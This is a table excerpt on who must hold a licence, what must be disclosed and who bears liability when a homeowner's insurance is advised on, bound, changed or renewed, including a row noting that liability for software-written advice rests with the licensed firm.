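| Advise | A company that urges her to apply to a particular insurer, or that discusses terms and also obtains policies | Whom the adviser represents; in the EU, the reasons for the recommendation | The licensed firm, even if software wrote the advice; the position of an unlicensed AI company is unsettled |
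| Bind | The insurer, or a producer with its authority; a licensed individual must sign the binder | The final terms and start date; in the EU, the product summary and her demands and needs | The insurer for the cover; the producer for getting what she asked for; the homeowner for her answers |
| Change | A producer who sells or advises on the change, but not a clerk who only records it | The old and new terms, the price and the effective date | The insurer for recording it correctly; the producer for any advice |
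| Renew | No separate producer if the insurer renews its own policy; the rules for binding apply if she switches | Any change in price or cover, with the notices that state law requires | The insurer for its offer and notices; the producer for notices it has to pass on |
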